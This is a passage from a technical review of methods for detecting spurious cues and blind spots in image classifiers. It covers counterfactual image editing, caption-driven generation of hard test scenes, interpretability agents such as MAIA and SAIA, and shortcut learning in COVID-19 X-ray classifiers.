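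Graffiti is a useful confirmation because Neuhaus and colleagues had already found it in other classifiers with another method. The track cue was new. A program had labelled that direction "tracks", but the before-and-after pictures showed that the cue was a central view along the line, not just rails somewhere in the photograph. The edited pictures often contained no car, and the classifier called the empty track a freight car. The program's label for the top direction, "bin", was even less helpful.

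The result for the track has limitations. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that these edits often rearranged the whole scene, so the track was not the only thing that changed. The classifier also had only two labels to choose from, and an empty track is neither kind of car. Its answer therefore shows which label the track favors, but is not an error like calling a passenger car a freight car. On real photographs with tracks, the classifier got only 1 of 17 passenger cars and 1 of 28 freight cars wrong.

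The number 40 shows that the effect was not confined to one or two pictures. It is not an error rate, because it depends on how many photographs were close enough to the boundary for the edit to cross it and on how well the decoder rendered the result.

### The planted water jet

The researchers also tested a classifier that told fireboats from lifeboats. The cue they studied was the water jet that Neuhaus and colleagues had documented. A classifier trained on the ordinary photographs was at least 99.6% accurate on new ones, which left almost no fault to repair, so the researchers created one by filtering the training set. They kept only fireboat photographs in which the dictionary's water-jet direction was active and lifeboat photographs in which it was inactive. This left 1,406 training photographs in which the jet predicted the label.

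DiDAE ranked the water jet first. The researchers had planted this cue, so the result tests whether the ranking can recover a known answer and is not a discovery about ImageNet. The test was also fairly easy, because they had selected the photographs using one of the dictionary's own directions, so the list was certain to contain a good match. A cue that no single direction captures could be much harder to find.

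The test does show why it matters to rerun the real classifier on the decoded pictures. The linear formula predicted that the water jet would flip 444 photographs. The real classifier's prediction changed on 109 of the decoded pictures, and a second pass through the encoder confirmed 92. A ranking based on the formula would have placed another direction, which the naming program had labelled "hertfordshire", just below the planted cue, with 309 flips, but only four of those survived both checks.

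Bender and colleagues also tested the ranking on artificial images that each contained several three-digit numbers. The label depended on whether 128 was present, and they planted 713 as the spurious cue. The directions for these two numbers were the top two in a dictionary of about 1,000, and no other direction had a verified flip. The encoder for this test had been trained to recognise the numbers, so the result confirms that the ranking works when the directions are almost ideal.

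### Comparison with slower editors

Bender and colleagues compared DiDAE's edits with those of five other methods on three classifiers with planted cues. One classifier judged the brightness of a square, one detected blond hair and one detected cancer in tissue, with the same confounders as in the earlier tests. The main measure was Gain, the percentage by which one round of retraining on the edited pictures narrows the gap between a classifier's average group accuracy and 100%. An improvement from 60% to 90%, for example, is a Gain of 75.

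On the squares, SCE did better than DiDAE, with a Gain of 90.6 against 77.0. DiME reached 69.1 and ACE 38.8. SCE restricts its edits to regions, which suits these images because the square and the background occupy separate parts of the picture. SCE had also led in the January comparison by Bender and Morik, by 88.8 to 82.6.

DiDAE scored highest on faces, with 35.5 against 23.4 for SCE and 16.0 for DiME. Hair colour and signs of gender overlap in a face, so confining an edit to one region separates them less well. On tissue, DiDAE averaged 35.0 and SCE scored 22.2, but this lead is less certain because DiDAE's result varied by about 10 points between runs and the researchers had the resources for only one run of SCE.

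Another method, a diffusion autoencoder with a single direction per classifier, represented approaches such as *Global Counterfactual Directions*. Its edits changed hair colour, make-up and gender together, and its Gain on faces was 5.0. It flipped no labels on the squares. Its fixed step size may explain part of that failure, so the result does not show how well other single-direction methods would do.

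SCE still flipped labels more reliably than DiDAE on faces. For 96.5% of the photographs, at least one of SCE's edits changed the answers of both the classifier and a separately trained copy, compared with 58.9% for DiDAE. But Bender and colleagues found that many of SCE's flips came from mask-like textures on the face, which can change both networks' answers without showing a meaningful cue. The earlier comparison, in which SCE had a large lead, also counted flips that carried over to a copy, so its measure has the same weakness.

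Another explanation for DiDAE's missing flips is that the classifier relied on both hair and gender, so when an edit changed one, the other still supported the old label. This could also distort a ranking. If either of two cues is enough to support the label, removing only one may not change the prediction, and both would rank too low.

DiDAE also had help that an auditor might not have. For faces, it used two directions fitted to labels for blond hair and gender, so the cue to consider was already specified. For the squares, it used an encoder trained to measure the brightness of the square and of the background. Only the tissue dictionary came from unlabelled data. The freight-car ranking is therefore better evidence that DiDAE can find an unsuspected cue, although it is based on one new example.

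DiDAE's clearest advantage is speed. On the squares, it produced about 48 edited images a second on one graphics processor, while SCE produced 0.02. At those rates, 1,000 edits take DiDAE 21 seconds and SCE about 14 hours. These figures exclude training the generator, which all the methods need. The squares are only 64 pixels wide, and the gap narrows on more detailed images. On tissue images, DiDAE produced 0.35 edits a second, about 17 times as many as SCE, so 1,000 edits would take it about 48 minutes.

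## Writing new test scenes in words and keeping the ones that fail

A text-to-image model can draw scenes that rarely appear in photographs, such as a dragonfly perched on a porcelain teacup, which lets researchers test classifiers on them. A language model writes or alters a caption, the text-to-image model draws it, and the classifier labels the picture. The caption still names the same object, so the true label should not change. If the classifier mislabels the picture, the cause may be a spurious cue or a knowledge gap.

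Each change to a scene is a phrase in the caption, so it is named from the start, whereas in the editing methods a search changes the picture and a person then has to name the change. The simplest caption-based versions need only the classifier's answers, not its gradients. However, they can test only what people put into words, and the picture may lack the object named in the caption.

### Captions that raise the error rate

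Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, developed an early version at DeepMind. They looked for captions *z* that make the classifier *f* fail more often than it does on ordinary pictures of the same object *y*:

P(*f(x)* ≠ *y* | *z*, *y*) > P(*f(x)* ≠ *y* | *y*).

The researchers generated pictures of flies from a plain prompt until ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, had mistaken 20 of them for bees. A captioning model described these pictures in short sentences, for example that the fly was on a yellow flower or that the background was green. The researchers added each sentence separately to the plain prompt and measured the error rate again. They then tried dropping adjectives, which left "it is on a flower".

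ResNet-50 mistook flies for bees in 0.0014% of the ordinary pictures and in 0.72% of the pictures of flies on flowers, about 500 times as often. Adding a net to pictures of crayfish raised the share labelled "chainlink fence" from 0.00047% to 1.73%. These rates count only gross errors, in which none of the three highest-scoring labels was correct or closely related. The relative increases are large partly because the starting rates were tiny.

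A generator asked for a fly on a flower might also draw a bee. Wiles and colleagues checked 2,000 of their generator's pictures and found that 1.45% showed a clearly different kind of object. This was twice the rate at which the classifier labelled flies on flowers as bees, so they repeated the test with other generators and with real photographs. ResNet-50 labelled none of 30 fly photographs from Google Image Search "bee", compared with two of 30 photographs of flies on flowers. For crayfish, the number labelled "chainlink fence" rose from none to four. The photographs support both findings, but there were too few errors to tell much about the size of the effect.

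### Telling a spurious cue from a knowledge gap

Using the same method, Wiles and colleagues found that ResNet-50 labelled 0.30% of ordinary jeeps "snowplow", but 17.86% of jeeps parked in snow. It also labelled 4.46% of halved custard apples "mask", 14 times the usual rate. They attribute the jeep error to spurious context and the custard apple error to missing knowledge.

The wrong label can suggest whether a spurious cue or a knowledge gap caused the error. Snow often accompanies snowplows, so it could push the score towards "snowplow", whereas masks do not usually appear with halved fruit. A tester can check which explanation is right by changing one element of the scene at a time. The table shows the results to expect for the jeep under each explanation.

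| Picture | Snow is a spurious cue for "snowplow" | The classifier never learned what snowy jeeps look like |
|---|---|---|
| Jeep on a dry road | Correct | Correct |
| Jeep in snow | "Snowplow" | Wrong, with no particular reason for "snowplow" |
| Snowy road with no vehicle | Score for "snowplow" rises | No particular effect |
| Another familiar vehicle in snow | Score for "snowplow" rises | Correct |

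The first two rows show that snow matters, but the last two are needed to show why. Language-model agents such as SAIA can plan and run tests like these.

A spurious cue and a knowledge gap can both contribute to the same error. Wiles and colleagues took a picture of a mushroom in a hand that another classifier had labelled "snail", and used the classifier's internal activations to find the most similar training photographs. The closest ten all showed snails, with human skin and grass in the background, while the closest ten photographs of mushrooms had neither. The hand may therefore have been a spurious cue for "snail", and the classifier may also have had little experience of mushrooms in hands.

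### Editing one phrase at a time

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) starts with real photographs. A program captions each photograph, and a language model changes one element of the caption: the subject, another object, an adjective, the background, or the type of picture (for example, from a photo to a sculpture). A diffusion editor then edits the photograph to match the new caption and tries to preserve everything else, which isolates the change better than drawing a new scene.

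The tests covered four models and 15 ImageNet classes in which classifiers are known to rely on the surroundings. The edits lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 8.0 percentage points. Passing the photographs through the editor without changing the caption altered accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so the editor's processing did not cause the drop. Background changes had the largest effect on average. More surprisingly, ResNet-50 could fail to recognise a dog sled when schnauzers replaced the huskies pulling it.

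The edits sometimes removed the labelled object. For the class "space bar", one edit replaced a typewriter with a stapler, which has no space bar. When 15 people checked 50 edited pictures, the original label was still plausible in 95% of cases. The drops in accuracy were small, so wrong labels in the other 5% could explain much of them. ResNet-50 labelled 79.9% of the original photographs correctly, and losing the object in 5% of them could by itself account for about 0.05 × 79.9 = 4.0 points of its 5.8-point drop. Fifty pictures are too few, however, to establish the true share of wrong labels.

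### Three rounds in the Goldilocks Zone

Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, look for scenes that differ visibly from ordinary photographs but less than a sketch or a cartoon does. Their program builds up difficult scenes over three rounds:

1. It starts with a plain caption, such as "a photo of a dragonfly".
2. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, writes ten variants without changing the word "dragonfly". A variant can add another thing to the scene (a subject edit), change how the dragonfly looks (an adjective edit) or change the setting (a context edit). In the first round, each variant makes only one kind of edit.
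3. A second language model discards captions whose perplexity is 80 or more.
4. The text-to-image model SDXL draws one picture for each remaining caption.
5. An object detector, OWL-ViT, discards pictures in which it cannot find a dragonfly.
6. ResNet-50 scores the rest. The program selects the picture with the highest loss, −log *p*(*y* | *x*), which is the one where the correct label *y* gets the lowest probability.
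7. The caption of that picture becomes the starting point for the next round, which has to keep the earlier edits.

Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text. For a caption of *N* words or word pieces *w*ᵢ, it is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *p*(*w*ᵢ | the words before it)).

A value of 80 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 80 equally likely words. This filters out garbled captions but not impossible scenes. The dragonfly example gained a blurred pond background in the first round, tiny orbiting planets in the second and the teacup in the third.

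By the third round, a wrong answer could come from any of the three edits or from their combination. Finding the cause would require generating new pictures with only one edit each. Even those pictures may differ in other details, because SDXL draws every scene from scratch.

Sivakumar and colleagues tested classifiers on five image collections, covering general objects, food, cars, scenes and textures, and accuracy fell by about 45%. For vision-language models answering questions about pictures, accuracy fell by about 23%. In the vision-language tests, the researchers used Gemma-4 12B instead of ResNet-50 to select the hardest pictures, and kept only questions whose answer was a physical object that the detector could check for.

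Pictures selected with ResNet-50 also lowered the accuracy of eight classifiers that had played no part in the search, most of them much stronger than ResNet-50. Searches with five of those classifiers gave similar results. In one comparison on ImageNet classes, the average accuracy of four classifiers fell from 77.0% after the first round to 49.5% after the second and 24.0% after the third. Versions of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples or changes of image style did no better than the ordinary one.

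To find the most harmful edits, the researchers compared searches with each of six classifiers and looked for pictures that ranked hardest in all six. Hot-air balloons appeared in 569 of these. Three models not used in any search were 11.9 points less accurate on the balloon pictures than on other variants of the same scene from the same round. The drop was 9.4 points for telephone booths and 2.4 for chandeliers.

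The balloon result is hard to interpret because "balloon" is an ImageNet label. If a classifier outputs "balloon" for a picture of a dragonfly beside a hot-air balloon, the label matches an object in the picture, but the test counts it as wrong. The error may come from the presence of a second object rather than from a spurious cue or a knowledge gap. Subject edits were also the most harmful of the three kinds of edit in a separate test, so competing objects may account for part of the overall drop.

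### Is the object still in the picture?

Sivakumar and colleagues tested whether the classifiers fail because the pictures are synthetic. When they generated pictures from the plain captions, accuracy fell by at most 1% compared with real photographs, and sometimes rose, so the use of synthetic pictures alone does not explain the failures.

This control does not show that the generator still draws the object when the caption mentions more things. When Wiles and colleagues asked for a salt shaker with a slice of lemon on its side, their generator drew the lemon but no recognisable salt shaker. A classifier that labels such a picture as something other than a salt shaker may be right, but its answer still counts as a failure.

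The detector is meant to remove these pictures. To check it, Sivakumar and colleagues had seven people examine 699 pictures generated without the detector, and then ran the detector on the same pictures. The detector's results matched the people's judgments on 521. It rejected 99 pictures that contained the object and passed 79 that did not.

The researchers report a score of 84%, calling it recall in the main text and precision in the supplement. Precision is the share of passed pictures that contain the object, and recall is the share of pictures containing the object that pass. The counts fit precision better. If the 79 mistakes are 16% of the passed pictures, about 494 pictures passed, 415 of them correctly, and the detector correctly rejected about 106. If 84% were the recall, the detector would have correctly rejected only about one.

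On the first reading, about 185 of the 699 pictures (26%) lacked the object. The detector missed about 43% of these, so 16% of the pictures it passed still lacked the object.

Selecting the hardest picture could make this worse. A good classifier should give "dragonfly" a low score when there is no dragonfly, so a mislabelled picture has a good chance of being selected. For ImageNet, the first round produced 54,008 pictures from 9,950 starting photographs, or about five each. If each picture independently had a 16% chance of lacking the object, the chance that at least one in five did would be

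1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 58%.

If such a picture always had the highest loss, more than half of the selected pictures would be mislabelled.

The first-round results suggest that the effect is smaller than this. Classifiers rarely name an object that is absent, so with an average accuracy of 77%, probably at most about 23% of the test pictures lacked it. By the third round, accuracy is 24%, so many more could lack the object. The omission can also carry over between rounds, because a caption that led SDXL to leave out the object may be selected as the basis for the next one. It is unclear whether the accuracy figures cover only the hardest pictures, since the reported test sets contain several pictures per photograph in each round. If they cover every picture that passed the detector, the effect of selection would be weaker.

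Sivakumar and colleagues do not rule out this problem. The plain captions do not test for it, and the researchers do not say whether the 699 pictures in the human check were among the hardest. Transfer to other classifiers does not rule it out either, because a wrong label lowers every model's score.

### What happens when researchers keep the failures

Studies of other test sets show that the concern is realistic. For *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) generated objects with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials. CLIP labelled about 94% to 96% of the full pool correctly. They then kept only the pictures that four models got wrong, and other classifiers labelled about 8% to 22% of these correctly. Most of the difficulty therefore came from selection. Unlike Sivakumar and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues had people check the selected pictures before releasing them.

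*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured how keeping only the images that classifiers get wrong changes the share of wrong labels. It used ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which people have relabelled twice. According to the newer relabelling, 11.1% of all the original labels are wrong, compared with 61% among the photographs that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong.

The share of wrong labels among the surviving images is *θ* = *πc*/*f*, where *π* is the share of wrong labels before selection, *c* is the share of mislabelled images that survive, and *f* is the share of all images that survive. When Guo applied ImageNet-D's four-model rule to the real photographs, 10.8% survived and 41.4% of those had wrong labels. Since *π* was 0.111, *c* was 0.414 × 0.108 / 0.111, or about 40%, while only about 7% of the correctly labelled photographs survived. These figures describe the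 rule before any human check, not the released ImageNet-D.

Generated pictures can stop matching their labels in the same way. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) changed latent codes until a classifier made a mistake, then asked people what the pictures showed. With a diffusion model, only 49% to 56% of the recognisable teddy-bear failures still showed a teddy bear, compared with 86% to 93% for pizza. That search did not use an object detector, so the Goldilocks pictures may match their labels more often. The difference between the two classes suggests that an average detector error rate can hide classes whose labels are wrong much more often.

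Removing wrong labels does not remove all the difficulty. Guo tested 36 other models on ImageNet photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, and their accuracy was 22%. On 444 of these photographs that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled object, it was 44%, still low for these models. The Goldilocks pictures probably contain real failures as well, but the 45% drop is not a reliable estimate of how many. Having people label a sample of the hardest pictures from each round would give a better estimate.

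### Failures that need a changed image and a changed question

For a vision-language model, the true answer depends on the text as well as the picture. Duan, Lin and Yang (2026), in *VLTEST*, look for failures that occur only when both have changed. Each test compares four inputs:

- the original image and text;
- the changed image with the original text;
- the original image with the changed text;
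- the changed image with the changed text.

The model has to answer the first three correctly and the last one wrongly. In one example, a model correctly judged that a picture matched the caption "Two women play tennis on a blue court". It was still correct when only the court's shade and texture changed, and when only the caption changed, to "Two females are playing tennis on a blue court". With both changes, it wrongly answered that the picture and caption did not match.

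The image generator represents a picture as a 32 × 32 grid of reusable visual elements. The program replaces the 15 most common elements with others and decodes the new grid. As with the GAN and autoencoder edits, the "original" used for comparison is also a decoded image. Other language models rewrite the text and filter out versions that seem to change its meaning.

Duan and colleagues address the weakness in the Goldilocks procedure by checking the true answer after finding an apparent failure. A separate vision-language model first checks whether the original answer still holds, without access to the tested model's answer. It then evaluates the tested model's answer. It confirmed 81.7% of the apparent failures. In most of the other cases, the edits had changed the true answer. When people checked samples of the confirmed failures, they agreed with 88.8% to 94.6%, depending on the task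 and type of failure.

The four-part test rejected 22.5% of apparent failures with both changes. In 8.3% of all such failures, each change alone preserved the true answer but the two together altered it, so checking the changes separately would have missed these cases.

On models trained for particular tasks, the method found 91 to 197 confirmed joint failures per 1,000 tests of combined changes. On four general-purpose models, including the older GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it found 112 to 250.

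Most of these failures do not require a special interaction between image and text. Suppose the correct answer scores 3 points higher than the wrong one, and each change alone reduces this lead to 1. Each change removes 2 points, so together they should reduce the lead to 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, and the model should fail. If each change alone reduced the lead only to 2, together they should leave a lead of 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and a failure would mean that the combination reduced the lead by more than the sum of the separate effects. Only 16.5% of the joint failures that the researchers could analyse were of this second kind.

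The large counts also include many similar failures. On average, each original image and text produced joint failures involving about 106 image variants and 102 text variants, so there are far fewer distinct faults. The image edits replace visual elements that have no names, so a joint failure shows that a combination of changes confuses the model, but not which visual feature was responsible.

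## Agents that propose and test hypotheses about a classifier

In the caption-based searches, researchers fix the procedure in advance. A multimodal language model, which reads images as well as text, can run more of the investigation itself when connected to a classifier and image tools. Such a system, called an agent, proposes an explanation for the first results and chooses the next test accordingly.

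Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, built an early one, MAIA, around the model GPT-4V. GPT-4V writes short programs, a computer runs them, and the results go back to GPT-4V. The programs can:

- get the classifier's score for any picture, or the activation of one neuron;
- retrieve the 15 ImageNet validation photographs that score highest;
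- generate pictures from captions;
- edit a picture according to a written instruction;
- describe pictures, or summarise what several of them have in common.

A separate copy of GPT-4V writes the descriptions without access to the earlier experiments, so that the current hypothesis can't influence them.

In one test, MAIA examined a small network trained to recognise four dog breeds, each usually shown against a particular background. When the backgrounds changed, the network labelled 73.1% of the pictures correctly. MAIA tested 50 informative neurons and kept 22 that seemed to respond to one breed on any background. A simple classifier trained on those 22 neurons, still using the skewed data, scored 83.7%. A standard statistical method that selected 22 neurons from the same data scored 75.7%. With a small balanced dataset, however, that method scored 86.5%.

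MAIA had some help in this test. Its instructions listed the backgrounds and told it to reject neurons that depended on anything other than the dog. Its test pictures also probably looked much like the training data, because it generated them with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the training pictures came from version 1.4.

MAIA sometimes stopped too early. In one case, a generated underwater picture activated a neuron more strongly than any of the photographs had, and MAIA based an overly specific description on that picture. MAIA was instructed to update hypotheses only when activations were higher than in previous experiments, which may have contributed to the error. Rott Shaham and colleagues concluded that a person still had to supervise MAIA to catch such mistakes.

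### One cycle of SAIA

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, added a check on the agent's conclusion. Their system, SAIA, has similar tools to MAIA but uses the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their teddy bear example shows one cycle:

1. SAIA looked at high-scoring photographs, tested several possible cues on generated and edited pictures, and concluded that the classifier favoured teddy bears in educational settings.
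2. A separate copy of the language model wrote captions for two sets of ten pictures. One set showed teddy bears in educational settings, which should score high, and the other showed teddy bears elsewhere, which should score low.
3. A text-to-image model drew the pictures, and the classifier scored them.
4. The two sets did not separate as expected. The highest scores went to pictures of a child interacting with the bear, rather than to educational settings in general.
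5. SAIA refined its hypothesis to interaction with a child and started another round of tests.

If the average scores of the two sets differ by more than a threshold, SAIA stops and reports its conclusion. Otherwise, it receives the 20 pictures and their scores, along with ten high-scoring photographs. The instructions attribute the old conclusion to "a fellow scientist", which may make the language model more likely to reject it.

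SAIA runs at most ten rounds and usually stops after two to four. If no conclusion passes, it returns the one that best matched the classifier's behaviour. Each round takes 10 to 20 minutes, and ten rounds cost about $3.

Repeating a small test makes it easier to pass by luck. Suppose a conclusion passes if it correctly predicts whether the score is high or low for at least 15 of the 20 pictures. A conclusion unrelated to the classifier, with a 50% chance of being right on each picture, would pass about 2% of the time. Among ten such conclusions, the chance that at least one passes is about 19%. SAIA's threshold uses average scores, so these are not its error rates, but the same problem applies.

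### The 130 models

To test SAIA against known answers, Li and colleagues built 130 models with 18 kinds of planted cue, including colours, materials, settings, and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each model combines two existing networks, an object detector and an attribute detector, instead of being trained on skewed data. One is supposed to recognise teddy bears but relies on the presence of a young person, which fits the conclusion in the example.

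The object detector first looks for a teddy bear. If it finds none, the model returns a low random score. If it finds one, the attribute detector looks for a young person. The model returns the object detector's full score *s* if a young person is detected and a reduced score otherwise.

A number *α* controls the reduction. Li and colleagues call *α* = 0.9 the strong setting and 0.5 the weak one, but they print no formula and their descriptions conflict. The main text calls *α* a multiplication factor, which would make 0.9 the milder reduction, and the appendix labels *α* = 1 "no discount". However, the appendix also reports that accuracy falls as *α* rises. The formula that best fits this result is

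score without the cue = (1 − *α*) · *s*.

If *s* is 0.8, the score without a young person would then be 0.08 at the strong setting and 0.40 at the weak one.

These cues are all easy to put into words, because the researchers planted most of them by giving the attribute detector a written description. SAIA's instructions also suggest looking for effects of setting, age and gender, and their examples include a preference for white dogs or for surfboards on beaches. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether SAIA would detect a cue as unexpected as the border padding in the aeroplane photographs.

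### What the scores measure

Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three alternatives. The first described what the highest-scoring images had in common, without running experiments. The second was a MAIA-style agent with SAIA's tools and language model but no self-check. The third ran ten such agents and chose the best conclusion.

Their main measure, the predictiveness score, is the share of 20 generated pictures that the description predicts correctly. As before, ten of the pictures should score high and ten should score low. SAIA's predictiveness score generally rose from round to round and was higher than those of all three alternatives at both settings.

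This measure favours SAIA because it is nearly the same as the self-check SAIA uses to decide whether to continue. A wrong description can also score well. Suppose the planted cue is a child, and the generator draws children in eight of the ten educational settings and in none of the other pictures. The description "educational settings" would then predict 18 of the 20 scores correctly, or 90%, despite naming the wrong cue.

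A second measure uses no generated images. GPT-4 received the true description of the planted cue and two candidate descriptions, one from SAIA and one from an alternative, and chose the candidate closer in meaning to the true description. At the strong setting, it chose SAIA's description in 59% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the alternative. The preference was weaker at the weak setting.

This is a modest advantage, since a rate of 60% could mean that SAIA's description was clearly better for one model in five and that GPT-4 chose at random for the rest (20% plus half of 80%). The comparison is still useful because a wrong description can't benefit from what the generator happens to produce. But GPT-4 had to choose one description even if both were wrong, so the result doesn't show how often SAIA identified the planted cue.

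SAIA outperformed the ten-agent group by about as much as it outperformed a single agent. This suggests that choosing the most predictive of ten conclusions did little to make the description more accurate. Revising a conclusion after a failed check seems to have helped more.

### Two cues and unexpected cues

Li and colleagues did report how often the agents found the right answer for ten additional models, each with two planted cues. Five of these models gave a full score only when both cues were present, for example when a bench was wooden and on a beach. SAIA found both cues in four of the five, while the MAIA-style agent never found both.

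In the other five models, either cue was enough. SAIA found both cues in one model (20%), one cue in another and neither in the remaining three. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stops after finding the first cue, but this can explain only the model where it found exactly one. Another likely reason is that removing one cue doesn't change the score while the other is present, which may also have distorted DiDAE's ranking. For example, one model gives a wooden bench on a beach the same full score after an edit that only turns the wood into metal or only moves the bench to a city. For this model, SAIA settled on traditional park benches in natural settings.

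SAIA also scored lower on predictiveness when the cue went against a stereotype, such as an apron detector that preferred aprons on men. The generator may be part of the reason, since it almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie. Li and colleagues varied the share of men in such pictures while SAIA examined a tie detector that relied on men. SAIA found the cue every time but needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men, probably because gender then varied too little between pictures to reveal its effect.

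The language model could also guess from stereotypes that an apron detector is biased towards women, without learning anything from the experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in an agent that explained parts of language models. That agent could sometimes infer the published explanation from superficial hints, and it seemed to have memorised at least one. Cues that go against stereotypes are therefore a better test of whether SAIA learns from its experiments, and its scores on them improved over successive rounds.

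### Teachers, scientists and pedestrians

Li and colleagues also applied SAIA to two widely used models, CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8. They then checked the reported cues on real photographs. The table gives average scores with and without each cue.

| Model | Object | Reported cue | Generated pictures, with / without | Real photographs, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
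| CLIP | Scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8 | Pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |
| YOLOv8 | Biker | View from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |

CLIP's scores measure similarity to a caption, so they aren't comparable with YOLOv8's detection scores. The effect of classrooms shrank from 0.05 on generated pictures to 0.02 on real ones. For wine glasses, another object that SAIA examined in CLIP, the difference fell from 0.06 to 0.01.

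It is also unclear whether CLIP is making a mistake. A teacher outside a classroom may look like any other adult, so the room is reasonable evidence of the person's job. But a pedestrian away from a crosswalk is still a pedestrian, and a detector for self-driving cars needs to find pedestrians in either place.

The pedestrian result was much larger on real photographs than on generated ones. But the real photographs were not edited pairs, so the people away from crosswalks might also be smaller in the picture or partly hidden.

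### Agents and alternatives in 2026

SAIA uses a language model from 2024, and a current one would probably plan better experiments. But more experiments don't always help. The agent that Haklay and colleagues tested made 6,382 tool calls and did about as well as a language model that received a fixed set of results and answered once. That study concerned language models, so it doesn't contradict SAIA's advantage on images, but it shows why an agent should be compared with a simple baseline.

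*Where Does Weight-Space Programming Help in Repairing Vision Models?* (2026) similarly compared ordinary scripts with an agent that repairs vision models by editing their weights. The scripts did about as well as the agent once researchers knew what kinds of fault to expect, but the agent could also repair faults that nobody had written a script for.

The MAIA design is still in use. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of it to name visual concepts, running smaller language models on local computers and telling the agent to conclude after 25 rounds.

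Other work has made the tests stricter. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a statistical test to check whether a vision model's error rate rises steadily as a suspected feature becomes stronger. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) compares each edit that adds or removes a suspected cue with control edits from the same editor, because redrawing a picture can itself change the classifier's score. It also corrects for the number of hypotheses tested, since some could otherwise pass by luck.

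Stricter tests can't reveal a cue that no hypothesis covers. In one run of *Peel, Don't Whack* on a waterbirds classifier, the system proposed 16 hypotheses about backgrounds and none about a watermark, so the editor never tested the watermark.

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for cues in the real photographs that a vision-language model ranks highest for a query such as "person". It uses neither an agent nor an image generator. A captioning model describes all the photographs in a collection, and a program compares how often each feature appears in the top-ranked ones and in the whole collection. For one model, Asian women were 18.7 percentage points more common among the top results than in the whole collection for one set of faces, and 16.8 points more common for another.

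Caption errors can shrink the measured difference. If the captioning model reports a smile in 80% of smiling faces and 10% of the others, a true difference of 20 points between the top results and the whole collection appears as (0.8 − 0.1) × 20 = 14 points. The direction is still correct if the error rates are the same in both. But the method can't separate features that usually occur together, which editing the pictures could do.

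## Medical classifiers that read the hospital, the marker or the treatment

Features in medical images often occur together because of how hospitals work. Staff tend to X-ray a very sick patient in bed with a portable machine, and the picture may also show a pacemaker or a chest drain from earlier treatment. Technicians in different hospitals use different lettering to mark the left or right side of the body. A classifier can learn to predict disease from any of these features.

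### COVID-19 and the source of the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported classifiers that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained classifiers in the same way to find out what they learn (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*). Their 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and their 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital.

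Every difference between the two sources therefore matched the label perfectly. This is worse than the earlier tissue example, where the hospital agreed with the label in 98% of images. Group accuracy could not have revealed the fault, because two of the four combinations of source and label contained no images.

The classifiers did well on new images from the same sources but lost about half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Classifiers trained on the Spanish collection also did well on images like those they were trained on and poorly on the first collection. The Spanish collection had seemed safer to train on because its positive and negative images came from one region and one research team published both. However, the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the negatives and positives dated from different periods.

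The size of the network did not explain the drop, because much simpler networks had the same problem. The drop also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This check mattered because the published images might have shown more obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and could include infected patients with clear lungs.

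To see what distinguished the positive images from the negative ones, they trained a CycleGAN. This kind of GAN has two generators. One, *G*, turns a negative X-ray into one that looks positive, and the other, *F*, does the reverse. A discriminator for each direction compares the results with real X-rays of the target kind. The training also penalises the difference

‖*F(G(x))* − *x*‖,

so that converting an X-ray and converting it back should return the original. This discourages the generators from replacing the patient with somebody else, and it means that nobody needs X-rays of the same person with and without the disease.

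When *G* made an X-ray look positive, it made the lungs more opaque, which is a real sign of COVID-19. The generators also often added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The border changes probably reflect differences in how patients were positioned. The classifiers' heatmaps highlighted some of the same areas, along with arrows and other annotations that appeared only in the positive images from publications and websites.

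The CycleGAN learned from the two sets of images without access to the classifier. Its edits therefore show how the sets differ, but a classifier might ignore any of those differences. To check this, DeGrave and colleagues ran their classifiers on the edited X-rays. The classifiers reliably assigned the X-rays to the new class, so the edits must have changed enough of the features they used to alter the result. However, each edit could alter the lungs, the markers and the borders together, so this test did not show which change mattered.

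The researchers then changed one feature at a time by hand. They swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, and for comparison swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. In their main example, the new marker raised the negative image's log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The opposite swap lowered the positive image's log odds by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. They computed the p-value as

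*p* = (*r* + 1) / (*n* + 1),

where *n* is the number of random swaps and *r* is the number that had a larger effect than the marker. The reported values, 0.005 and 0.001, mean that four of the 1,000 random swaps beat the marker on the negative image and none did on the positive one.

Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57. These examples show that markers and shoulder position can strongly affect the classifier, but not how often they determine its output. A random patch is also a fairly weak control for a bright letter. Swapping in a different letter that appears equally often in both sets would have been a stricter control.

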